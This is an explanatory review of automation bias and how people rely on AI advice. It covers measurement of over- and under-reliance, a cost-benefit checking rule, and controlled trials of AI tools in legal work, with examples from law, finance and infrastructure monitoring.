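# Automation bias and reliance on AI advice in law, finance and infrastructure monitoring

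## What automation bias is and how reliance on advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice while neglecting available evidence that the advice is wrong. Psychologists first documented it in simulated flight tasks in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to monitor the aircraft and recommend actions to crews. Researchers have since studied it most in aviation and medicine, but many other jobs now also have a machine that makes recommendations and a person who decides. Software labels documents for lawyers in lawsuits, scores loan applicants for bank staff, and raises alarms for the operators who watch power grids and pipelines.

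The person is usually there to catch the machine's mistakes. That works only if the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, which researchers call calibrated or appropriate reliance. People sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. It is hard to tell from the literature how often trained people make these errors, partly because researchers have counted different things under similar names.

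### The terms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal example of a commission error, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. The lawyers would have found the mistake if they had looked up the cases.

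Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. The term refers to how the operator checks, so an operator can be complacent for months without making a mistake, until the system fails. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Researchers don't always distinguish the two terms. Romeo and Conti (2025) treat them as interchangeable in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments.

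Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that people don't always act on. For example, a busy reviewer may distrust a tool but still approve its output with little scrutiny.

Algorithm aversion is narrower than under-reliance. It means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. Someone who ignores good advice from both software and colleagues is under-relying on advice but isn't averse to algorithms. People's opinions of a tool are also weak evidence of aversion. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but still relied on it.

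The examples below are invented, to show how each term applies in the three fields.

| Term | Law | Finance | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission error | A lawyer cites a case that an AI tool made up, without looking it up | A loan officer approves an applicant whom the model rates safe, although the file shows missed payments | An operator shuts a valve on a false leak alarm while the pressure gauges read normal |
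| Omission error | A reviewer hands a privileged email to the other side because the software did not flag it | An auditor misses a duplicate payment that the anomaly detector passed over | An operator misses a falling tank level because no alarm sounded |
| Complacency | A reviewer checks one AI summary in a hundred when one in ten has an error | An analyst stops comparing extracted figures with the accounts, though the tool misreads some every week | An operator stops scanning raw readings, though the alarm system has known gaps |
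| Over-reliance | A reviewer accepts 6 of 10 wrong relevance labels (60%) | A loan officer follows 5 of 20 wrong ratings (25%) | An operator acts on 3 of 4 false alarms (75%) |
| Under-reliance | A reviewer rejects 9 of 90 right labels (10%) | A loan officer overrides 30 of 100 right ratings (30%) | An operator dismisses 2 of 40 true alarms (5%) |
| Algorithm aversion | A partner rejects a memo on learning that software drafted it, and would have accepted it from an associate | An analyst marks down a forecast labelled "model" and not the same forecast labelled "colleague" | An operator ignores a predicted overload from software and would act on the same warning from a neighbouring control room |

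### The 1999 flight-task experiment

The main error measures come from an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). *Does automation bias decision-making?* compared people who had a computerised monitoring aid during a simulated flight task with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of such studies, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, 100 events required attention.

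The aided half of the participants had a message panel that announced events and recommended responses. The panel failed to announce six events, and for six others it displayed an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these participants that the panel could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate, so participants could find the right response by checking those instruments.

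The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages for the published paper.

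When Skitka asked the aided students afterwards how often the panel's instructions had been right, their average guess was 82%, while the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the panel's accuracy and still followed most of its bad instructions, so blind faith in it does not explain their behavior very well. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the panel had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

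The aid also improved overall performance. Over all 100 events, the aided students made 88.67 correct responses on average and the unaided students 83.68. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and her co-authors stress that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, which is true of the events the panel missed. On the 88 events with correct prompts, however, the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85. The totals are consistent with these figures if the unaided students are credited with six correct responses on the false instructions, which they never received. On that assumption, the aided students made about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on events with correct prompts, about two fewer on events the panel missed, and about four fewer on events with false instructions. An aid can create new errors and still improve overall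 performance, so a study that reports only one of these results is incomplete.

These were students with a few minutes' practice and nothing at stake. Professional pilots did no better in a simulator. Aviation Today describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone would not be enough evidence to act on. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not significantly change it, though pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked more and made fewer errors.

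### When a mistake counts as automation bias

A wrong decision made with an AI system available is not by itself evidence of automation bias. People also make mistakes on their own, and the cases that software gets wrong are often hard for everyone. If a contract reviewer accepts an AI tool's wrong reading of an indemnity clause, but the clause is so unclear that she would have read it the same way alone, the advice did not cause her mistake.

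Comparing aided with unaided work on the same cases helps show how much the automation contributes to errors. Skitka and colleagues made this comparison for omission errors. The rate was 41% with the aid and 3% without it, so the difficulty of watching the gauges while steering could not alone explain the aided group's errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study that allows a similar comparison for commission errors. In that study, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error, so the 75% figure alone would have overstated the effect of the automation.

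The alternative is to show that the person neglected contrary evidence that was within reach. The student experiment relies on this kind of proof for errors made by following false instructions, because a person without the aid has no such instructions to follow. Jovchevski and colleagues make contrary evidence part of the concept. On their account, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if no conflicting evidence is available. They call the bias weak when someone never consults the evidence, and strong when someone sees it and follows the machine anyway. The two forms may need different remedies, since reminding people to check the evidence doesn't help those who have already seen it.

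They would also exclude errors by people whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. This exclusion matters a great deal outside the cockpit because checking can take much more time. A pilot can glance at a gauge in a second, but checking an AI tool's summary of a 200-page contract can take as long as reading the contract. A lawyer who accepts a false summary under an impossible deadline has literally made a commission error, but the deadline may explain the error better than bias does.

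### Counting accepted and rejected advice

For example, a reviewer uses an AI tool to help decide whether each of 100 documents is relevant to a lawsuit. The tool is right about 80 documents and wrong about 20. The reviewer accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Under-reliance is the share of right answers the reviewer rejects, which is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers the reviewer accepts, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

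Each decision has only two possible answers, so whenever the reviewer rejects the tool's answer, she either corrects an error or introduces one. She corrects eight errors and introduces four, which leaves her with 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions, four more than the tool alone.

Her agreement rate, the share of cases in which she accepted the advice, is 76 + 12 = 88%. That number reveals none of this, because very different reviewers can share it:

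| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 92% | 68% |

The third reviewer overrides the tool twelve times and is wrong every time. The override rate, the share of cases in which the final human decision differs from the recommendation, doesn't distinguish the three reviewers either, since it is 12% for each of them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same objection to studies that measure reliance by agreement alone, and they excluded such studies from their review.

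In general, if p is the tool's accuracy, u the under-reliance rate and o the over-reliance rate, then

agreement = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

final accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

The reviewer improves on the tool only when the share of cases where she corrects an error, (1 − p)(1 − o), exceeds the share where she spoils a right answer, pu. The same habits can therefore help with a poor tool and do harm with a good one. If the first reviewer used a tool that was right 98% of the time, and still rejected 5% of its right answers and accepted 60% of its wrong ones, she would correct fewer than one error per hundred cases and spoil about five right answers. Accuracy would fall from 98% to about 94%.

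A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad and rejects 12% of it at random is a useful benchmark. He would accept 88% of both the right and the wrong answers. The first reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so she does tell right answers from wrong ones, even though an over-reliance rate of 60% looks very poor on its own.

In real tasks with more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still make a different mistake, so the 84% becomes an upper limit. Computing either rate also requires knowing which advice was right. Experimenters often know because they planted the mistakes in the advice (seeded errors), but a bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

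### Weight of advice

Accept-or-reject counts do not suit estimates such as an expected loss or a sum in damages, where people can move part of the way. For these, researchers ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A credit analyst expects losses of 4% on a portfolio, sees a model's figure of 10% and settles on 7%. The analyst's weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the analyst had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

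*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) collects typical values for the weight people give to advice. A weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. On average, people move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, a weight of 0.3. In one study, general practitioners who used an AI tool to judge cancer risk averaged 0.54. Since people tend to give outside advice little weight, a low weight on a machine's advice doesn't demonstrate algorithm aversion unless the same advice from a human is shown to receive more.

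The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It gives a negative value when a person moves away from the advice and a value above 1 when a person overshoots it. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1, which can distort the average. Others divide the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of movement. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 20 has a weight of −1 on the original formula and 0.33 on the alternative, the same score as someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice.

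A larger limitation is that weight of advice doesn't account for whether the advice is correct. Someone with a weight of 0.9 will do well if the model is good but very badly if it isn't.

### Trained professionals in medicine

Medicine has the most evidence on practising professionals, and it serves as a baseline for other fields. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images two weeks later with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

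The AI reduced the mean error on average, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count reversals, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided assessments, a pathologist moved their estimate across the threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

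Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6 to 11% that an earlier review had found in other medical specialties. The denominator is all 560 aided assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the assessments, for instance, the same 38 switches would be 27% of its errors. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the 65% from the flight task or with any other over-reliance rate.

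On the other hand, the study may overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. Pathologists are known to differ in their estimates of tumour cells, and the same pathologist may well give different estimates a fortnight apart, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without advice. The same doubt applies to the weight of advice, which averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues used the version of the measure that ignores direction, so any change between the two rounds counts as movement towards the AI. The difference between the timed and untimed averages is more informative than either average alone.

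In another experiment, by contrast, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied what professional radiologists could see when they judged a case. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to the underweighting and partly to the radiologists treating the predictions as statistically independent of their own information. When a person and a machine draw on the same evidence, their agreement is weaker support for a conclusion than agreement between independent sources, so a radiologist who overlooks this becomes too confident when the AI agrees. Agarwal and colleagues argue that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a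 human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI help.

Other radiologists have made serious errors by following AI advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI-suggested risk scores. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study of underweighting, said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), "We're stuck between distrust and dependence". The two findings are compatible because a group can give a good system too little weight over a whole caseload and still follow it too often in the cases where it fails, just as the first reviewer in the worked example has both an under-reliance rate and an over-reliance rate.

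Much of the research could not detect that combination. The most common measure of automation bias in the 35 experiments Romeo and Conti reviewed is agreement with incorrect recommendations, which captures over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice. Eleven of the 35 come from health care and three from finance. Raees and Papangelis looked for studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did and found 22, of which 20 used novices.

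## Why professionals in different fields might check AI advice differently

A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute or two, while a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a credit rating was right. Differences like these affect how easily people can check advice and how much they learn about its accuracy, so findings about pilots and radiologists may not apply to law, finance or control rooms.

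### A simple checking rule

The following rule is an illustration rather than a published result, but it helps to show which differences matter. Checking a piece of advice pays when

(1 − a) × d × L > c

Here a is the advice's accuracy, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss the decision-maker bears if an error goes undetected, and c is the time and effort a check takes. L and c must be in the same units, such as minutes or dollars.

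Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, a check finds 60% of its errors, a missed error costs 100 and a check costs 2. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, so the check is worth making. Changing any one of the first three values can reverse that:

| | a | d | L | Expected benefit | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
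| More accurate advice | 0.98 | 0.6 | 100 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| Smaller loss | 0.95 | 0.6 | 50 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Less effective check | 0.95 | 0.3 | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | No |

People rarely know a, so they estimate it from feedback on whether past decisions were right. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision or bear its consequences, sets L. A bank may lose a large sum on a bad loan while the officer who approved it loses nothing. Expertise changes d and c because an experienced contract lawyer finds more mistakes in less time.

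In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a more general model with a similar trade-off. Its workers are perfectly rational, but some still check less than their employer would like because they don't bear the employer's losses. Small differences in skill can also produce very different behaviour. With the starting values above, a reviewer should check every case if they find 41% of errors, but none if they find 39%.

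More accurate tools make it harder to motivate people to check. With d at 0.6 and c at 2, L must exceed 67 to justify checking a tool that is right 95% of the time, and 1,667 if the tool is right 99.8% of the time. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if an employer pays a fixed sum per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − a). The cost of more complicated schemes that reward only accuracy also grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the advice and paying a bonus for catching them, so the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

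People do seem to respond to the effort and benefits of checking, at least in simple tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online lay workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the workers saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied on it more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route, which visibly crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong, reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones. In a separate experiment with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose. The participants were lay people solving puzzles for a few dollars, so the results can't show how strongly a lawyer or banker would respond, but their direction fits the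 rule.

Quicker checks aren't always more effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the rule's terms, c fell and d stayed about the same.

Checking advice can be difficult because the evidence is complicated or because other work competes for attention. Many researchers have regarded multitasking, like that in the flight task, as the main cause of automation bias. In their literature review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found the bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where advice was complicated to verify. They caution that few studies tested statistically for a difference from a control condition. If the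 bias does occur in single tasks, a contract reviewer with nothing else to do could also be prone to it.

### Mistakes, choices and lapses

Someone who believes the tool in the starting example is 98% accurate will put the benefit of a check at 1.2 and stop checking. This is complacency, because the tool is only 95% accurate, so each skipped check saves 2 but gives up a benefit of 3.

Another reviewer may know that the tool is 95% accurate but bear only half the loss from a missed error. The benefit of checking is then only 1.5 for her, so skipping the check is rational, although her employer, who bears the full loss of 100, would want her to check. A third reviewer may intend to check but lose concentration. An experiment that measured only over-reliance could not distinguish these reviewers, yet they need different remedies. Publishing the tool's true error rate should help people who have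 overestimated its accuracy. It won't help someone who already knows the error rate and has too little at stake to check, and neither better information nor higher stakes can be relied on to prevent lapses of attention.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time people lose by misjudging how often errors occur when they can choose how long to check. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the true error rate is above about 8.5%, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. With stakes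 like these, trusting a tool too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much.

Lijo tested the idea on an AI model that reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The result shows how underestimating the error rate can reduce checking when a reviewer has explicit costs to weigh, but not how people would behave.

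*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) draws on users' own accounts of working with AI. They said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and that further checks seemed less worthwhile after repeated success. Some realised only later that they had not been checking properly. The same person can choose to check less in some cases and fail to notice a lapse in others, which makes it difficult to sort people into types.

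### When experience leads to good judgement

Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments on errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studies of how fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about whether to trust experts' intuitions, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The cues people can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and people need prolonged practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

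A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players can't predict the next card, but good bets pay off over time, so players can learn to recognise them. It is harder to learn to predict the price of an individual share, because the current price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because an unfounded intuition can feel just as convincing as a sound one.

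A professional may be an expert in one task and not in another. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse with signs of fraud. Financial analysts may be good at assessing a company's commercial prospects without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

Reviewing AI advice requires knowledge of both the subject and the tool. A lawyer with thirty years' experience may understand indemnity clauses thoroughly but not know how often a new AI tool misreads them. Her experience raises d, but she needs feedback on the tool's output to estimate a, and the next software update may make her estimate obsolete.

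Checking provides some of this feedback, but it can make a tool look better than it is. In the starting example, the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a check finds 60% of the errors, so a reviewer who checks everything finds an error in 3% of cases. Unless she allows for the errors she missed, she will conclude that the tool is 97% accurate. She would then estimate the benefit of checking at 0.03 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.8, which is less than the cost of 2, and stop checking. After that, her own checks would give her no more evidence to correct the mistake.

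### How soon errors surface

The table compares seven tasks. The timings are rough, and they reflect how the work is organised rather than measured delays.

| Task | When an error usually comes to light | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Citation checking | In minutes if the lawyer looks up the case, or days to months if the court or the other side does | A real case that the tool has subtly misdescribed |
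| Contract review | Often years later, when the parties fall out over the clause | Errors in clauses that nobody disputes |
| Judging | Weeks or months after releasing a defendant who then misses court; longer for an appeal | Whether a detained defendant would have returned to court |
| Lending | Months or years later, when the borrower stops paying | Whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
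| Earnings forecasts | Within months, when the company reports its results | Whether a good forecast was skill or luck |
| Audit | Months or years later, through an inspection, a corrected account or a collapse | Misstatements that nobody discovers |
| Alarm monitoring | Minutes or hours later, when other readings or a field crew settle the matter | Small faults that never trigger an alarm |

Legal tasks differ greatly in how clearly an answer can be judged right or wrong. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that sorting requests for legal advice by area of law usually has a clear right answer, whereas reasonable lawyers can disagree about how to write a court filing. An invented citation in a filing is an unusually clear error because anyone with access to a legal database can discover it.

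Contract errors can last much longer, even when large sums depend on them. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) found blatant drafting errors in a sample of current sovereign bond contracts, under which governments borrow from investors. *Contract Hazards* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2025) describes the resulting costs in disputes over restructuring debt and which creditors have priority. If a borrower keeps paying, no one may ever have a reason to test the faulty clause.

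Loan officers and judges see the results of only some of their decisions. Even complete feedback might not make loan officers good at predicting defaults. Kahneman and Klein consider this task hard to learn because defaults are rare, and they recommend using algorithms instead of human judgement for it. They also cite an earlier review that listed court judges among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly.

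Analysts find out whether a forecast was right each time a company reports its earnings, although one good or bad quarter may be luck. Feedback on their long-term judgements is much slower and harder to interpret. Control-room operators may have the best conditions for learning, because physical systems are fairly regular and other instruments can often confirm a fault at once. But serious faults are rare, so operators may see hundreds of false alarms for every real emergency.

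### What the rule predicts

Lawyers will probably file few invented citations once they know that AI tools produce them. Suppose looking up a case takes five minutes and exposes a fake 95% of the time, and that filing a fake causes the lawyer 100 hours of work and trouble. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one citation in 1,100 is fake. If informed lawyers with time to check keep filing fake citations, they are probably inattentive or badly mistaken about the tool, rather than sensibly saving effort. Contract reviewers will probably over-rely on AI more than citation checkers do. Their experience should help them spot errors but do little to improve their estimates of a tool's accuracy.

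Judges can face criticism when a defendant they released commits a crime, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges should therefore be more likely to reject advice to release than advice to detain, unless following a recommendation shifts the blame away from them.

In finance, experience will probably improve analysts' reliance on AI forecasts more for quarterly earnings than for long-term share prices. Loan officers' overrides will probably add little accuracy and may reduce it. Officers are likely to examine ratings more carefully if the bank holds them responsible for defaults. Auditors will probably catch more wrong advice about receivables than about fraud.

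Control-room operators will probably judge common alarms well but do worse with rare failures that trigger no alarm, especially when they are busy with other tasks. Frequent false alarms could also lead them to dismiss some true ones, so the same operators may rely too much on the system when it raises no alarm and too little when it does.

It would count against the whole approach if, for example, analysts with years of quick feedback over-relied on earnings forecasts as much as contract reviewers over-rely on AI summaries. Feedback would then matter much less than the rule implies.

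### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that checking can only help, but people sometimes reject correct advice after checking it. If a reviewer in the starting example did this for 2% of correct answers, losing 100 each time, she would lose an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.9 per case. That would cut the benefit of checking from 3 to 1.1, which is less than the cost of checking.

The rule also implies that people should check a system less as it becomes more reliable. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, however, concludes that in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, the best pattern of monitoring is the same however reliable the automation is. If that also holds in control rooms, operators who look less often at a reliable system are making a mistake.

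Fatigue makes d fall and c rise over a working day, so a reviewer may check the tenth document properly and barely read the two-hundredth. A first draft can also influence the person who checks it. Kahneman and Klein describe how people give higher estimates of the average price of a German car if they are first asked whether it is above or below $100,000 rather than $30,000. The two groups' estimates can differ by as much as half the difference between the starting figures, and people confidently deny that the first question affected them. A lawyer who reads an AI tool's estimate of damages before making her own may be influenced in the same way, even if she then checks every step.

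Finally, people care about more than their personal losses. A loan officer may check carefully out of loyalty to the bank, even when nobody would trace a bad loan back to him. Loyalty can also reduce checking if the employer has invested heavily in a tool and wants staff to work faster.

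## Controlled experiments on legal work

Most randomised trials of AI in legal work compare how fast and how well law students work with and without it. The results bear only indirectly on automation bias, because a memo can earn a higher grade for structure that AI improved even though the student accepted a wrong statement of the law. None of the trials counted how much wrong advice people accepted, but some give clues about whether people checked the AI's work and what happened when they didn't.

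### Drafting with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how a language model affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota Law School each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work: drafting a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract with a house painter, a section of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client about a product warning. One group used GPT-4, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, for the complaint and the contract. The other group used it for the handbook and the memo. All the students had about two hours of video training, which taught them to assess an assignment themselves before using GPT-4. The researchers graded the work on a four-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

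| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

GPT-4 saved a statistically significant amount of time on every task, but only the contract grades improved significantly. It also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students on the complaint and the contract. A student who scored one point higher than another on a different task typically scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reported an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's effect on law exam results also depended heavily on a student's starting skill. Weak students may have gained because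 GPT-4 wrote better than they did, and some strong students may have accepted text that was worse than their own, but the grades are not enough to distinguish these effects.

In a survey before they knew their grades, the students rated GPT-4 most helpful for the contract and least helpful for the memo. Their ranking of the four tasks matched the order of the grade improvements. The students may have judged well when to rely on the tool, or they may simply have noticed where GPT-4 made them faster, since the percentage of time saved follows the same order. Knowing that a tool is good at contracts also doesn't help a user find the clause it got wrong.

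The students had little reason to look for errors. They received a flat $300 and were told to work as if for a fee-sensitive client, stopping when they would be comfortable submitting the work to a supervisor. They may have saved some of the time by checking less. On the memo, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about a third of a grade point to a gain of about a fifth, so they don't rule out that the faster work was of lower quality.

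### Newer tools and invented sources

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two AI tools from 2024. Vincent, made by the legal research company vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, worked through a problem before answering. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), the 127 participants, all law students at Michigan or Minnesota, each did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

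Quality improved on four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Both tools also cut the time students needed on five of the tasks, by 12% to 37%. The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Accuracy clearly improved only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document the researchers had supplied.

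Accuracy matters most for over-reliance, and the trial came closest to measuring it by counting hallucinations (invented material, such as cases that don't exist) in the students' finished work. There were 11 in work done with o1-preview and three in work done with Vincent. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent had about as many as students without AI. If every student finished both tasks with each tool, there were 254 pieces of work per tool, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview work and 1% of the Vincent work contained a hallucination.

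Those low percentages aren't over-reliance rates, because they leave out the hallucinations that students noticed and removed. Students would have accepted 92% of o1-preview's hallucinations if it produced 12 and they caught one, but only 10% if it produced 110 and they caught 99. The trial therefore can't show whether few hallucinations remained because students looked up their citations or because the tools rarely invented any. Lawyers file invented citations in practice, and Scientific American describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have addressed AI errors.

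### Learning the law with AI

People who let a machine read for them might understand less and so become worse at spotting its mistakes. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested part of this worry in a trial they published in April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* puts the number of participants at approximately 100, all upper-level law students. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The subject was an obscure area of property law, restrictions that stay attached to an object when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, gives details of the four tasks:

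| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarising the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to new facts, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students who used AI for the first memo wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better than the others'. They also wrote better second memos without AI, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says this later advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students understand the rules, and that they then applied this understanding on their own.

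The advantage on the second memo may also have come from better notes, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and those who had used AI had better first memos. Controlling for the quality of the first memo would remove the advantage in either case, so it cannot separate better notes from better understanding. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students answered them without the sources. Early AI use did not reduce comprehension on those questions, but the advantage that the researchers emphasise was on the second memo. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI did no harm than that it improved students' legal reasoning.

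The way students used Gemini probably matters too. They had instructions to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. A student who does all this, rather than copying the summary, has studied the material, possibly more thoroughly than one who runs out of time on the fifth source. Schwarcz acknowledges that a different design might have produced the harm he expected, and that a single three-hour experiment can't show what years of AI use would do to a lawyer's skills.

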